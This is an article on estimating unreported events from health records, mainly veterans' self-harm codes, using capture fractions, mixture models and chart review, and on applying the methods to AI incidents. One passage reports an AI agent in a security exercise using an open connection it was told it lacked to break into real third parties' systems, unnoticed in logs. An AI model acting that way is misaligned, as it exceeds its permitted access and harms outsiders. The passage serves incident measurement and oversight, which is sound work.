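# Estimating Unreported Events from Health Records, and Whether the Same Methods Could Count Unlogged AI Incidents

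## What it means for an event to go unreported, and what records alone can show

Public health agencies count suicide attempts, infections and injuries largely from administrative records, such as hospital billing codes, emergency-department datasets, and clinic and laboratory reports to the state. These records miss some events, and epidemiologists have developed several ways to estimate how many. People who track harm done by AI systems rely on records with similar gaps, but it is an open question whether the same methods would work there.

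A patient may attempt suicide by swallowing too many pills and recover in an emergency department, where the doctor writes nothing about why the overdose happened. A coder then turns the doctor's notes into diagnosis codes. In the United States, every poisoning code specifies the intent as accidental, self-harm, assault or undetermined. Under the rules in force since October 2026, in the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) from CDC, the federal public health agency, the coder must enter "accidental" if the notes don't give an intent. The coder can use "undetermined" only if the record states that the intent cannot be determined. The suicide attempt therefore gets the same code as an accidental overdose.

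About 70% of nonfatal poisonings in the US are labeled accidental, according to *Predicting and differentiating accidental and self-harm drug poisonings using health records data* (Simon, Wellman and colleagues, 2026). Most of them probably were accidents. For *Accuracy of ICD-10-CM encounter diagnoses* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022), a blinded panel read the clinical notes behind 302 injuries and poisonings coded as accidents and found documented self-harm intent in 24 of them (7.9%). These patients had all reported frequent suicidal thoughts beforehand, so the share among patients in general is likely lower. But the panel could only find intent that somebody had written down, so it may have missed some cases.

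An event here is something that happened and meets a stated definition, whether or not anyone recorded it. The overdose above, for example, is a self-harm event no matter how it was coded.

### Where events get lost

An event enters a database only if someone recognizes it, someone logs it, and someone passes the record on to whoever keeps the count. Epidemiologists mainly divide missed cases by whether the person sought care. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) uses "under-ascertainment" for infections in people who never seek care, and "underreporting" for infections in people who do seek care but whose cases never reach the public health agency. Underreporting includes under-diagnosis, where the clinic fails to identify the infection, and under-notification, where the clinic identifies it but the notification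 fails. The pill overdose is a case of underreporting, since the patient did see a doctor. It was under-diagnosed if the doctor never learned the patient's intent, and under-notified if the doctor did.

Cases are lost at each step between infection and report, and these losses multiply. In a worked example from Gibbons and colleagues, 90% of infected people have symptoms, 60% of those with symptoms seek care, and the system reports 55% of those who seek care. The agency hears of only about 30% of infections (0.90 × 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.297), even though each step keeps more than half of the cases. Working backwards from 1,000 reported cases gives about 1,800 people who saw a doctor, 3,000 with symptoms and 3,300 infections.

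It helps to know at which stage more cases are lost. For *Salmonella* in the United Kingdom, one community study in their review estimated that 3.4 people fell ill for each one who saw a doctor (under-ascertainment), and 1.4 saw a doctor for each one the system reported (underreporting). A Dutch study estimated 5.8 and 4.3. If these estimates are right, better reporting by doctors would recover far more cases in the Netherlands than in the United Kingdom. But the intervals are so wide (0.4 to 32.2 around the British 3.4) that the contrast is only suggestive.

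Records can miss self-harm at comparable points. Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the Number of Self-Harm Events Not Identified by Encounter Diagnoses*, list three that their chart review could not detect: the person may not seek care, the clinician may record no injury or poisoning diagnosis, or the diagnosis may be too unspecific to turn up in a search. Hang, Innes and Hope (2025) found losses at a later stage in Victoria, Australia. In *Comparison of the Victorian emergency minimum dataset (VEMD) human intent coding descriptor*, they compared the notes on 607 emergency presentations with the field in which staff record the intent behind an injury. The notes contained 120 suicide attempts, counting preparatory acts, but the field showed only 30 of them. Of the 90 missing, 36 had an emergency diagnosis that captured the suicidality, so staff had noticed it in those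 cases but had not recorded it in the intent field.

The same stages apply to an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by operating software tools, but they can come in a different order. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described an incident from the previous January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a cybersecurity exercise. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the model broke into the systems of real third parties. The company had the transcript, a log of sorts, from the start, but nobody noticed what was in it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on July 30, 2026, described three other break-ins found in a review of roughly 141,000 stored transcripts. That review missed the set that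 included the January run. Staff came across it in August, while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator.

A doctor records only what she has noticed, whereas an AI agent's activity is often logged before anyone has noticed an incident in it. A person or monitoring program must then recognise the incident in the log. Outsiders cannot easily judge how often this succeeds. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), developers do not currently disclose what fraction of their internal agents' activity they monitor at all.

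The last stage is reporting onward. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases of AI incidents contain only what someone has made public or volunteered, while the records developers keep on their own systems can stay inside the company. Much of what becomes public does so through the press. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a comparison of 1,901 AI incidents with corporate risk disclosures, lists among its limitations that the databases therefore lack incidents no journalist covered and over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

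### Reporting propensity and capture fraction

Reporting propensity is the probability that a true event ends up in a given record system, which is about 30% in the infection example. The capture fraction is the share of all true events that a database holds. Hang and colleagues measured a capture fraction directly and found it was 25% (30 of 120 attempts). They counted only attempts that had brought the patient to psychiatric triage in a hospital, so the fraction of all attempts in the district would be lower, by an amount that cannot be determined from their data.

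If every event had the same propensity, the two numbers would agree apart from chance. Usually events differ, and severe ones are more likely to be reported. The *Salmonella* figures that Gibbons and colleagues collected include an Australian study with a factor of about 1.8 for bloody diarrhoea lasting five days or more, and about 143 for non-bloody diarrhoea lasting a day or two. Those factors correspond to propensities of roughly 55% and 0.7%.

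The capture fraction therefore depends on both the mix of events and people's reporting habits. Suppose, as an invented example, that people report half of all severe events and 5% of mild ones. With 100 of each, the database holds 55 of 200 events, or 27.5%. If mild events then grow to 900, it holds 95 of 1,000, or 9.5%, even though reporting habits haven't changed.

The propensity to report also changes over time. Gibbons and colleagues expect a larger share of cases to come to light in outbreak years, when media coverage is heavy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes two opposing trends in reports to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws on news stories and volunteers. More public attention to AI brings in more reports, while individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The proposal offers only a suspicion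 that the second effect is much stronger.

### Why a count cannot show its own gaps

An agency that receives 20 reports of an event in a year cannot tell from those reports alone whether 20 events happened or several hundred, and the standard model of undercounting shows why.

The model starts from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a fixed period when they happen independently of one another at a given average rate. Call the average λ. Each event then has the same probability p of reaching the records, independently of the rest. To find the probability of exactly z reports, add up over every possible true number y of events:

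P(z reports) = Σ (e^(−λ) λ^y / y!) × (y! / (z! (y − z)!)) × p^z (1 − p)^(y − z), for y = z, z + 1, z + 2, …

The y! cancels. Taking everything that does not depend on the number of missed events, k = y − z, outside the sum leaves

P(z reports) = e^(−λ) (λp)^z / z! × Σ (λ(1 − p))^k / k!, for k = 0, 1, 2, …

The remaining sum equals e^(λ(1 − p)), so the expression reduces to e^(−λp) (λp)^z / z!. This is again a Poisson distribution, with mean λp. The two unknowns, λ and p, appear in it only as a product.

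The rows below use invented numbers.

| True events, mean λ | Reporting propensity p | Reports, mean λp | Missed events, mean λ(1 − p) | Chance of exactly 20 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 20 | 0 | 8.9% |
| 40 | 50% | 20 | 20 | 8.9% |
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 980 | 8.9% |

An average of 100 events a year reported at 20% gives the same average count, the same year-to-year scatter and the same chance of any particular count as an average of 20 events reported in full. More years of data give the agency a better estimate of λp, the mean number of reports, but don't show which row it is in. After one year with 20 reports, the mean is uncertain by about 9 in either direction, and after ten such years by about 3. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021) point out in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* that p = 1, meaning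 nothing is missing, is always a possible solution, so counts alone can never rule it out.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions determine a single value for it. In this model, only the product λp is identifiable, not λ or p separately. If outside evidence establishes that p is 20%, λ becomes identifiable and equals 20 / 0.2 = 100. All the methods for estimating missing events depend on adding information in some such way, and an estimate is only as good as the information added.

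In *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018) modelled tuberculosis case counts from 557 small regions of Brazil from 2012 to 2014. They used social conditions such as unemployment and crowding to predict the true number of cases, and the speed with which patients start treatment to predict the reporting rate. The counts still could not separate the overall number of cases from the overall reporting rate, because the likelihood (the probability that a model gives to the observed data) is the same for every pair of values with the same product. Since they had no region with complete reporting, they added a prior belief about the average reporting rate, drawing on World Health Organization estimates that Brazil detected 91%, 84% and 87% of its cases in those three years. The model could then estimate how underreporting varied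 among regions, but the national level came largely from the WHO estimates.

Even when a model can in principle separate the number of events from the rate of reporting, it may not be able to in practice. Brennan and colleagues simulated a simple model of this kind, in which one known variable drives the number of events and a different one drives reporting. In 5,000 runs of 50 observations each, the 95% interval for the second variable's effect on reporting always included zero, however strong the true effect was, so an analyst could not have told whether reporting rose or fell with that variable.

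Raw counts of AI incidents also depend on how much the systems are used, which is often unknown. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates three factors behind any raw count: reporting propensity, the frequency of harm per unit of use, and exposure, which is the amount of use during which an event could occur, such as miles driven or agent sessions. If reports triple, use may have tripled, the systems may have become three times as harmful, or journalists may have become three times as likely to report incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to separate these factors by combining incident data with stand-ins for exposure, a correction for late reports, and Google search trends as a gauge of public attention. This can help estimate changes in reporting propensity but not its level,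 since a rise in the share of events reported from 2% to 4% doubles the reports just as a rise from 40% to 80% does. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects public posts about AI systems that appear to deceive or work against their users, states that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, but that nobody can determine by how much without developers' internal monitoring data.

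### What can break the tie

Four kinds of extra information can separate λ from p. The features of the records may do this through a mixture model, which treats records without the relevant code as a blend of missed events and true non-events. This is reasonable because a patient without a diagnosis code may still have the condition, as *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (2023) points out. A modelled pattern over time may also work, because underreporting weakens the link between one period's count and the next. However, *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* (2018) shows that the answer then depends on having the right model of how past cases feed into later ones. A second list helps through its overlap with the first, which is the idea behind capture-recapture. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*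 (2022) applies a similar idea to residents' reports to city authorities, where the first report establishes that a problem exists and repeat reports identify the reporting rate. Finally, an audit sample, which researchers draw from the records by a known rule and examine closely, measures the missed share directly.

The sections below illustrate the mixture model with self-harm among US veterans, the pattern over time with infection counts, overlapping lists with work injuries and opioid dependence, and the audit sample with hospital charts. The question for AI incidents is whether any existing record supports one of these four methods, under assumptions that hold well enough to yield a number. The candidates are registers of self-driving car collisions, public databases built from news reports, developers' own logs, and regulators' files. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of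 missing AI incidents using these methods, so applying them to AI is mainly a proposal to test.

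## Self-harm missing from veterans' diagnosis codes, estimated with a mixture model

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the US armed forces. Its database has a record for every enrolled patient, with or without a diagnosis code for self-harm. In *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans’ Electronic Health Records*, Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues (2026) studied a random quarter of the patients with at least two years of enrolment, 1,329,120 people. In records from October 1999 to August 2019, 24,625 of them (1.85%) had a self-harm code. The researchers estimated how many of the other 1,304,495 had also harmed themselves.

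The event in this study is any history of self-harm, with or without suicidal intent, so a veteran with five episodes counts once. Veterans with a diagnosis code for self-harm are the labelled records, and all others are unlabelled. The mixture model estimates the mixing proportion α, the share of unlabelled records that belong to veterans who have harmed themselves.

A mixture model can estimate α only if the database describes people without a recorded event as well as people with one, so the method cannot work on a list of only reported incidents.

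### A ceiling on the number of hidden events

Let x stand for the features of a record, such as the patient's age and other diagnoses. Write f_p(x) for how common those features are among true events, f_n(x) for how common they are among non-events, and f_u(x) for how common they are among unlabelled records. Then

f_u(x) = α f_p(x) + (1 − α) f_n(x)

Researchers can measure f_u directly. They can also measure f_p from the labelled records if recorded events are a random sample of all true events, an assumption called "selected completely at random". That leaves two unknowns, α and f_n.

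The last term can't be negative, so α f_p(x) can't exceed f_u(x) for any x. Dividing by f_p(x) gives

α ≤ f_u(x) / f_p(x) for every x, and therefore α ≤ the minimum of f_u / f_p

In this example with invented numbers, a computer program scores each record by how much it resembles the labelled events, and an analyst sorts the scores into three bands.

| Score | Share of labelled events | Unlabelled records (10,000) | Ratio f_u / f_p |
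|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 600 (6%) | 0.10 |
| Middle | 30% | 1,400 (14%) | 0.47 |
| Low | 10% | 8,000 (80%) | 8.0 |

The smallest ratio is 0.10, so at most 10% of the unlabelled records, or 1,000, can be hidden events. If hidden events score like labelled ones, 1,000 of them would include all 600 high-scoring records in the file. A total of 1,100 would require 660 high-scoring records, which is more than the file contains.

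Smaller values of α fit equally well. There may be no hidden events, with 6% of non-events scoring high. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) gives the general argument. For any α that fits, some of the hidden events can be moved into the non-event group and f_n adjusted to match. This lowers α but leaves the total f_u unchanged, so the data can't rule out the lower value. Jain, Delano and colleagues (2020), in *Class Prior Estimation with Biased Positives and Unlabeled Examples*, describe the permitted values as an interval from zero up to the ceiling. Simple counts are also always consistent with zero missing events, but here the features add an upper limit.

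### When the ceiling equals the answer

Dividing the mixture equation by f_p and taking the minimum shows how far the ceiling can be from the truth:

minimum of f_u / f_p = α + (1 − α) × minimum of f_n / f_p

The ceiling is α plus an overlap term. The overlap term vanishes only if some feature values occur among true events and almost never among non-events, a condition called separable components. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) describes a strict version, in which some set of feature values occurs with at least a minimum frequency among events and never among non-events. Records in that set must all be events, so they can be used to work out how many events there are.

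Theorists usually work with a weaker condition, irreducibility, which requires that no part of the non-event group has exactly the same distribution as the events. It can hold even when both groups cover the same range of values. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two bell curves with different averages, where the events are at least as spread out as the non-events. Far enough out in one tail, non-events become vanishingly rare relative to events, but in practice an analyst would be estimating α from the few records in that tail.

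Suppose that in the example 2% of non-events also score high. The high band's share of records is then 0.06 = 0.60α + 0.02(1 − α), which gives α = 0.04 / 0.58, or about 6.9%. That means 690 hidden events instead of 1,000, so the ceiling was too high by nearly half. Even this small overlap matters because non-events are so numerous. 2% of 9,310 non-events is 186 records, almost a third of the high band.

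Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the true proportion as the samples grow if the components are fully separable. If the components overlap somewhat, they can only guarantee that the estimate comes within a fixed distance of the true proportion, so collecting more records may not remove the error.

Outside knowledge can turn the ceiling into an exact figure. Each record has some probability of being an event, and Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, show that multiplying the ceiling by the highest of these probabilities gives the true share of events. In the example, the highest probability is 414 / 600, or 69%, in the high band, and 0.69 × 10% is 6.9%. An upper limit on that probability also helps. If someone could establish only that no more than 80% of high-scoring records are events, the ceiling would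 fall from 10% to 8%. Researchers usually learn such a probability by reading some of the records.

Zhu and colleagues doubt that irreducibility holds in several common applications. One of their examples is predicting who will buy a product, since no demographic profile makes a purchase certain. Another is underreported health conditions, such as smoking and intimate partner violence, which people of every kind sometimes fail to report.

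Self-harm probably belongs with these examples. The features that most helped distinguish veterans with a self-harm code from the rest included drug poisoning, thoughts of self-harm, antidepressant poisoning and borderline personality disorder. All of these are much more common among people who harm themselves, but none proves self-harm. The blinded chart review by Simon and colleagues illustrates this for poisonings.

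### When hidden events look different from recorded ones

The calculation so far has borrowed f_p from the labelled events. If hidden events have different features, 10% isn't even a ceiling.

Suppose coders mostly catch the obvious cases, so that hidden events score high, middle and low in the proportions 10%, 30% and 60% instead of 60%, 30% and 10%. Then the same 10,000 records could contain 3,000 hidden events, with 300 in the high band, 900 in the middle and 1,800 in the low one. The 7,000 non-events would fill the rest of each band. The maximum number of hidden events with these proportions is about 4,670.

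| Assumption | Hidden events | Hidden events by band (high / middle / low) | Non-events by band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden events score like labelled ones; no non-event scores high | 1,000 (10%) | 600 / 300 / 100 | 0 / 1,100 / 7,900 |
| Hidden events score like labelled ones; 2% of non-events score high | 690 (6.9%) | 414 / 207 / 69 | 186 / 1,193 / 7,931 |
| Hidden events mostly score low | 3,000 (30%) | 300 / 900 / 1,800 | 300 / 500 / 6,200 |

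All three rows add up to the same 600, 1,400 and 8,000 records. Overlap between the groups makes the estimate too high, and selective recording can make it far too low. An analyst who has only the scores can't tell which row is true.

Reading records from more than one band could tell them apart. If the labelled events were a random sample, multiplying each band's share of events by its ratio would give the same α in every band. In the middle row of the table, 69% × 0.10, 14.8% × 0.47 and 0.86% × 8 all come to about 6.9%. In the bottom row, the three bands give 5%, 30% and 180%. The last figure is impossible, so the analyst would know that the labelled events weren't a random sample.

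Selection completely at random remains the standard assumption in this field, according to *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026). The assumption can hold even if overdoses and cuttings look different from each other, as long as each makes up the same share of recorded and unrecorded events. It fails when coders are more likely to record one kind than the other.

Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, studied an easier version of the problem, in which the reporting propensity depends on features the analyst can see. They call the general problem ill-defined, since a record may be unlabelled either because an event was unlikely or because labelling was. If the propensity depends only on a few known features, such as the patient's age group, the analyst can split the data by those features and treat each part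 separately, provided each part contains some records that are certain to be events. In their example, any web page with a "buy" button is commercial, no matter which tags the labeller had seen. Medical records have few features that identify an event with such certainty.

### PULSCAR and PULSNAR

The veterans' data has 159,049 features, too many to estimate f_u and f_p directly. Praveen Kumar and Christophe Lambert of the University of New Mexico, who also worked on the veterans study, developed two programs that reduce the features to one score and described both in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*.

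The simpler program, PULSCAR, assumes selection completely at random. It works in three steps:

1. It trains a classifier to tell labelled records from unlabelled ones. The classifier is XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Each record gets a score between 0 and 1 from a version of the classifier that hasn't seen it.
2. It draws a smooth curve through the scores of the labelled records and another through those of the unlabelled records. These curves stand in for f_p and f_u.
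3. It tries values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.0001 and looks for the point where f_u − α f_p, the part left over for non-events, first touches zero.

Jain and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a single score, from a classifier trained to separate labelled from unlabelled records, can preserve the ceiling on α. Intuitively, a good classifier gives its highest scores to the records where f_u / f_p is smallest, and those records set the ceiling.

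A small error in the curves near the top of the scale can change the answer. A common way to draw such a curve is to put a small bell-shaped bump at each score and add up the bumps. Bell curves extend past the ends of the scale, so Kumar and Lambert use bumps based on the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. If the bumps are too narrow, a few unusual records can determine α, and if they are too wide, the two groups blur together. The program chooses the width whose curve best matches a histogram of the scores.

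To find where the leftover first touches zero, PULSCAR takes the absolute value of the leftover's lowest point, adds a tiny constant so the result is never zero, and takes the logarithm. This quantity falls sharply as the lowest point approaches zero, and the program picks the α where its slope changes most. In one simulated dataset with a true α of 10%, the estimate was 10.68%. Kumar and Lambert report that the estimates were above the true value in all their simulations with random selection, as expected, since the method estimates an upper bound.

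PULSNAR is for cases where selection isn't random. It sorts the labelled events into clusters of similar events, using the features that best distinguish labelled from unlabelled records. It then runs PULSCAR on each cluster against all the unlabelled records, and adds up the results:

α = α₁ + α₂ + … + α_c, for c clusters

Another invented example shows why this can help. Suppose that 80% of labelled events are overdoses and 20% are cuttings, and that each kind leaves a pattern in the records that non-events never show. Among 10,000 unlabelled records, 200 show the overdose pattern and 600 the cutting pattern, so there are 800 hidden events. PULSCAR would divide each pattern's share of the unlabelled records by its share of the labelled events, giving 2.5% for overdoses (2% / 80%) and 30% for cuttings (6% / 20%). It would use the smaller ratio, which implies only 250 hidden events. Coders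 catch overdoses so often that few are left among the unlabelled records, and this lowers the estimate for cuttings too. PULSNAR estimates the two kinds separately and adds 2% and 6% to get the correct total of 8%.

The sum can also be too high. If the program split the overdoses into two clusters with the same pattern, it would estimate 2% for each and 10% in total, or 1,000 hidden events, although only 800 records show either pattern. Kumar and Lambert acknowledge that this double-counting happens when selection is random. Their rule for choosing the number of clusters always returns at least two, so the analyst has to know beforehand whether selection is random. They add that in preliminary work on non-random data, which they don't show, extra clusters raised the estimate only slightly.

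Jain and colleagues avoid double-counting by assigning each unlabelled record to only one cluster. They estimate the share of events within each cluster and average these shares, weighted by the number of unlabelled records. But their proof that this gives the right answer requires that different kinds of event never have the same features and that events can be separated from non-events. PULSNAR's clusters are not guaranteed to meet these conditions, and Kumar and Lambert say its result may not be an upper bound.

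Kumar and Lambert tested PULSNAR on simulated records with five kinds of event. The five kinds were equally common among the labelled records but occurred in the proportions 1:2:4:8:16 among the hidden ones, and α ranged from 1% to 50%. PULSNAR's estimates were close to the true α throughout, while those of PULSCAR and the four competing programs were inaccurate for some or all values. Every kind of hidden event also appeared among the labelled ones, which made the test easier. Kumar and Lambert state this as an assumption, and warn that the programs may underestimate α where it fails.

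### What the two programs found in the veterans' records

Veterans without a self-harm code far outnumbered the 24,625 who had one. The researchers therefore grouped all the coded veterans with a similar number of uncoded ones, repeated this with different uncoded veterans until they had used nearly all of them, and averaged the estimates. They excluded the codes that define self-harm from the classifier's inputs, because otherwise it could have identified the coded veterans from those codes alone.

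PULSCAR estimated that 1.65% of uncoded veterans (α), or about 21,500, had self-harmed. PULSNAR, with 14 clusters, estimated 8.77%, or about 114,400. The capture fraction, meaning the share of all veterans with self-harm who were coded for it, is therefore about 53% with PULSCAR and 18% with PULSNAR, based on 24,625 coded veterans.

Both programs used the same records and the same kind of classifier, so the fivefold difference between their estimates comes from how they treat selection. Kumar and colleagues expected PULSCAR to give the lower figure because they think coding depends on the kind and severity of self-harm. That is plausible, but the gap doesn't confirm it, since splitting a uniform group of events into 14 clusters would also have raised the total. Coded veterans were also ten years younger on average than uncoded veterans and far more likely to have a personality disorder (10.3%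 against 0.43%). But most uncoded veterans presumably had no self-harm event, so this comparison shows little about how the hidden events differ from the coded ones.

The patients' charts provide better evidence. Reviewers found several veterans with a history of self-harm, typically a suicide attempt before they enrolled, that appeared only in the written notes. The researchers say PULSNAR would have missed these cases because it had no access to the notes. They are hidden events with low scores, like those in the bottom row of the table above. The researchers also describe veterans with high scores whose notes did not explicitly mention self-harm, but who had injuries or poisonings, major mental illness and substance use disorders. Some of them may have harmed themselves without anyone writing it down, and the others are non-events whose records resemble those of events.

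### Ninety-seven charts

To check PULSNAR's estimate, the researchers read the charts of 97 veterans who had no diagnosis code for self-harm. PULSNAR gives each veteran a probability of self-harm, and the researchers picked one uncoded veteran at random from each 1% band between 1% and 98%. No uncoded veteran had a probability outside that range.

Reading a chart took between 25 minutes and two hours, and many charts had more than 500,000 lines. Four of the researchers, all informaticists, searched them for keywords that a psychiatrist on the team had approved, then reviewed every case with the psychiatrist. They disagreed most about people who punch walls or doors. One reviewer counted many of these episodes as self-harm and reached 45 cases, while the others generally wanted evidence of intent. The final count was 39 of 97, using a broad definition that includes punching objects, so a stricter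 definition would probably give fewer.

Individual reviewers also missed cases, judging that there was no self-harm in 17 of 156 readings (10.9%) of charts that the group eventually classified as self-harm.

PULSNAR's probabilities for the 97 veterans added up to 48, so it predicted nine more cases than the 39 the reviewers found. To correct for this, Kumar and colleagues converted each probability p to its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), added the same constant c to all of them, and converted back. The 97 probabilities add up to 39 when c = −0.54. This multiplies everyone's odds by about 0.58, so a probability of 50% becomes 37%, 10% becomes 6.1%, and 2% becomes 1.2%.

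They then applied the same constant to all 1,304,495 uncoded veterans, which lowered α from 8.77% to 6.18%.

| Estimate | α | Uncoded veterans with self-harm | Capture fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PULSCAR (selection at random) | 1.65% | 21,500 | 53% |
| PULSNAR (14 clusters) | 8.77% | 114,400 | 18% |
| PULSNAR after chart correction | 6.18% (4.1 to 8.7%) | 80,600 | 23% (17.8 to 31.5%) |

The bottom row measures something slightly different from the others because the reviewers could confirm only self-harm that appears in the notes. The 23% is therefore the share of documented cases that have a code. Some of the drop from 8.77% may be real self-harm that no one documented. If so, the capture fraction for all self-harm is lower than 23%.

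### Whether one correction fits every score

The chart correction assumes that PULSNAR's log-odds are too high by the same amount for everyone, and the charts can be used to test this. Kumar and colleagues report that half of the charts PULSNAR classified as self-harm did show it (a precision of 0.5), and that these made up 62% of all the charts with self-harm. With 39 such charts, this works out to 24 of the 48 charts with probabilities of 50% or more, and 15 of the 49 with lower probabilities. The table compares these counts with the numbers expected from the probabilities. It is an illustration based on the published figures, not part of the study.

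| PULSNAR probability | Charts | Expected before correction | Expected after correction | Found by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 49 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 15 |
| 50% or more | 48 | 35.5 | 30.5 | 24 |
| All | 97 | 48 | 39 | 39 |

The corrected total is right because the researchers chose c to make it right. But the correction is too small for the high probabilities and moves the low ones in the wrong direction. If the corrected probabilities were accurate, the lower half would contain 15 or more cases only about 1% of the time.

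This matters because most uncoded veterans have probabilities below 50%. Their average is about 8.8%, so no more than about 18% of them can be at 50% or above. For the rest, over a million veterans, the correction removes cases although the charts suggest there should be more. Drawing one chart from each band gave equal weight to bands with very different numbers of veterans, and only nine of the 97 charts came from veterans with probabilities under 10%.

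The area under the curve (AUC) supports the same conclusion. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen chart with self-harm has a higher probability than a randomly chosen chart without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect. PULSNAR scored 0.68. For charts spread evenly across the scale, accurate probabilities would score about 0.83, with or without the correction (again an illustrative calculation). So PULSNAR's probabilities are too spread out, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low, and adding a constant can't fix that.

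Kumar and colleagues reply that the AUC is modest because PULSNAR used only coded data while the reviewers read the notes. They also argue that their charts were chosen to calibrate the overall estimate and weren't a representative sample for measuring how well the program tells people apart. The first point is a good explanation for the modest AUC. But the accuracy of the overall estimate is hard to separate from how well the program tells people apart, because a correction based on evenly spaced charts only carries over to a population of low scorers if the probabilities have the right spread.

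A better correction would also pull the probabilities toward the middle, which would fit both halves of the table. On a rough fit, it would raise a veteran's probability of 2% to 10% or more, instead of lowering it to 1.2%, and α would be above the original 8.77%. That estimate isn't very reliable either, since it depends on a handful of charts at the bottom of the scale, but it does show that the choice of correction matters more than the published interval suggests.

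The researchers list extrapolating from 97 charts to 1.3 million veterans as a possible source of error, which they say they partially addressed with a bootstrap. They drew 97 charts at random from the original 97, allowing repeats, solved for c again, and did this 100,000 times. The resulting interval for c, −1.14 to −0.03, gives an interval of 17.8% to 31.5% for the capture fraction. A c of −0.03 is almost no correction, so the charts barely rule out PULSNAR's original estimate. Since every repetition used a single constant, the interval leaves out the uncertainty about whether a constant is appropriate.

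They say that α can't generally be identified, so PULSNAR gives an upper bound, and they expected the charts to show fewer cases. The PULSNAR paper makes a weaker claim because, as explained above, double-counting and overlap push the estimate up, while hidden events unlike any coded ones push it down. They also compare the estimate with earlier studies, which found that roughly 6% to 16% of veterans had at some point injured themselves without suicidal intent. The share of veterans with coded or hidden self-harm falls in this range according to both PULSNAR (10.5%) and the corrected estimate (7.9%). PULSCAR's 3.5% falls below it, which counts somewhat against random selection. But the range is too wide to choose between the other two estimates, and the earlier studies measured a different set of behaviours, since they left out suicide attempts.

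Self-harm codes probably cover well under half of the veterans whose notes document self-harm. I think the evidence supports this weaker conclusion rather than the published figure of 23%.

 

The share is also probably specific to the VHA and to self-harm. Kumar and colleagues point out that VHA facilities receive federal funding for each enrolled patient instead of billing for each service, so they have less reason to code everything. Staff also record suicidal behaviour in a separate standard form, the Suicide Behavior and Overdose Report, so the VHA may know about an event that has no diagnosis code. In contrast, staff typically code post-traumatic stress disorder whenever they document it, because a diagnosis can entitle a veteran to disability benefits. The capture fraction can therefore be very different for another condition at the same hospitals.

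Reading 400 charts drawn at random from the uncoded veterans would have been a simpler design and would have avoided the question of how to correct the probabilities. If the true share is about 6%, around 24 of those charts would contain documented self-harm, and the 95% interval for α would be roughly 4% to 9%. That is about as precise as the published interval, and it requires no assumption about separable components, random selection or a constant shift. It would have required about four times as much reading.

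## Reading a sample of charts to check the estimate

Two research groups have reached very different estimates of how much self-harm US diagnosis codes miss. Kumar, Nestsiarovich and colleagues (2019), in *Imputation and characterization of uncoded self-harm in major mental illness*, concluded from insurance claims that only one in 19 self-harm visits had a self-harm code. Simon and colleagues (2020) read clinical notes and found that about nine in ten self-harm events had one. Much of the difference comes from how each group decided that an uncoded visit was self-harm.

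### One coded visit in nineteen

Insurance claims list diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions but contain no clinical notes. The database for the 2019 study covers about 137 million commercially insured Americans up to age 65, from 2003 to 2016. The researchers selected the 10.1 million people with at least two diagnosis codes for a major mental illness, in most cases depression. They merged visits no more than a day apart, so an emergency visit followed by a hospital stay counted as one visit. They left out purely outpatient visits, which almost never had a self-harm code. Of the remaining 20,783,244 visits, 83,113 (0.40%) had a self-harm code.

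They then trained a classifier to tell the coded visits from the rest, treating every uncoded visit as a true negative. It used 185,234 features, not including the self-harm codes. The classifier gave each visit a probability, and the probabilities of all the visits added up to 1,592,703, or 19 times the number of coded visits.

Treating uncoded visits as negatives can be a valid first step. PULSCAR does this and then estimates the hidden share separately, but the claims study has no such second step. Its classifier learned to predict codes, and the probabilities from such a classifier normally add up to about the number of codes in the training data. Here that total would be about 83,113, which includes no hidden events.

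The sum probably came out so much higher because of a weight. The published settings include one that multiplies the importance of each coded visit by the ratio of uncoded to coded visits, which is 249 in the full data. Analysts often do this to stop a classifier from ignoring a rare group, but it inflates the probabilities. A weight w changes a probability p into

wp / (wp + 1 − p)

so a visit with a 0.4% chance of having a code, which is the average, comes out at 50%, and a visit with a 1% chance comes out at 72%.

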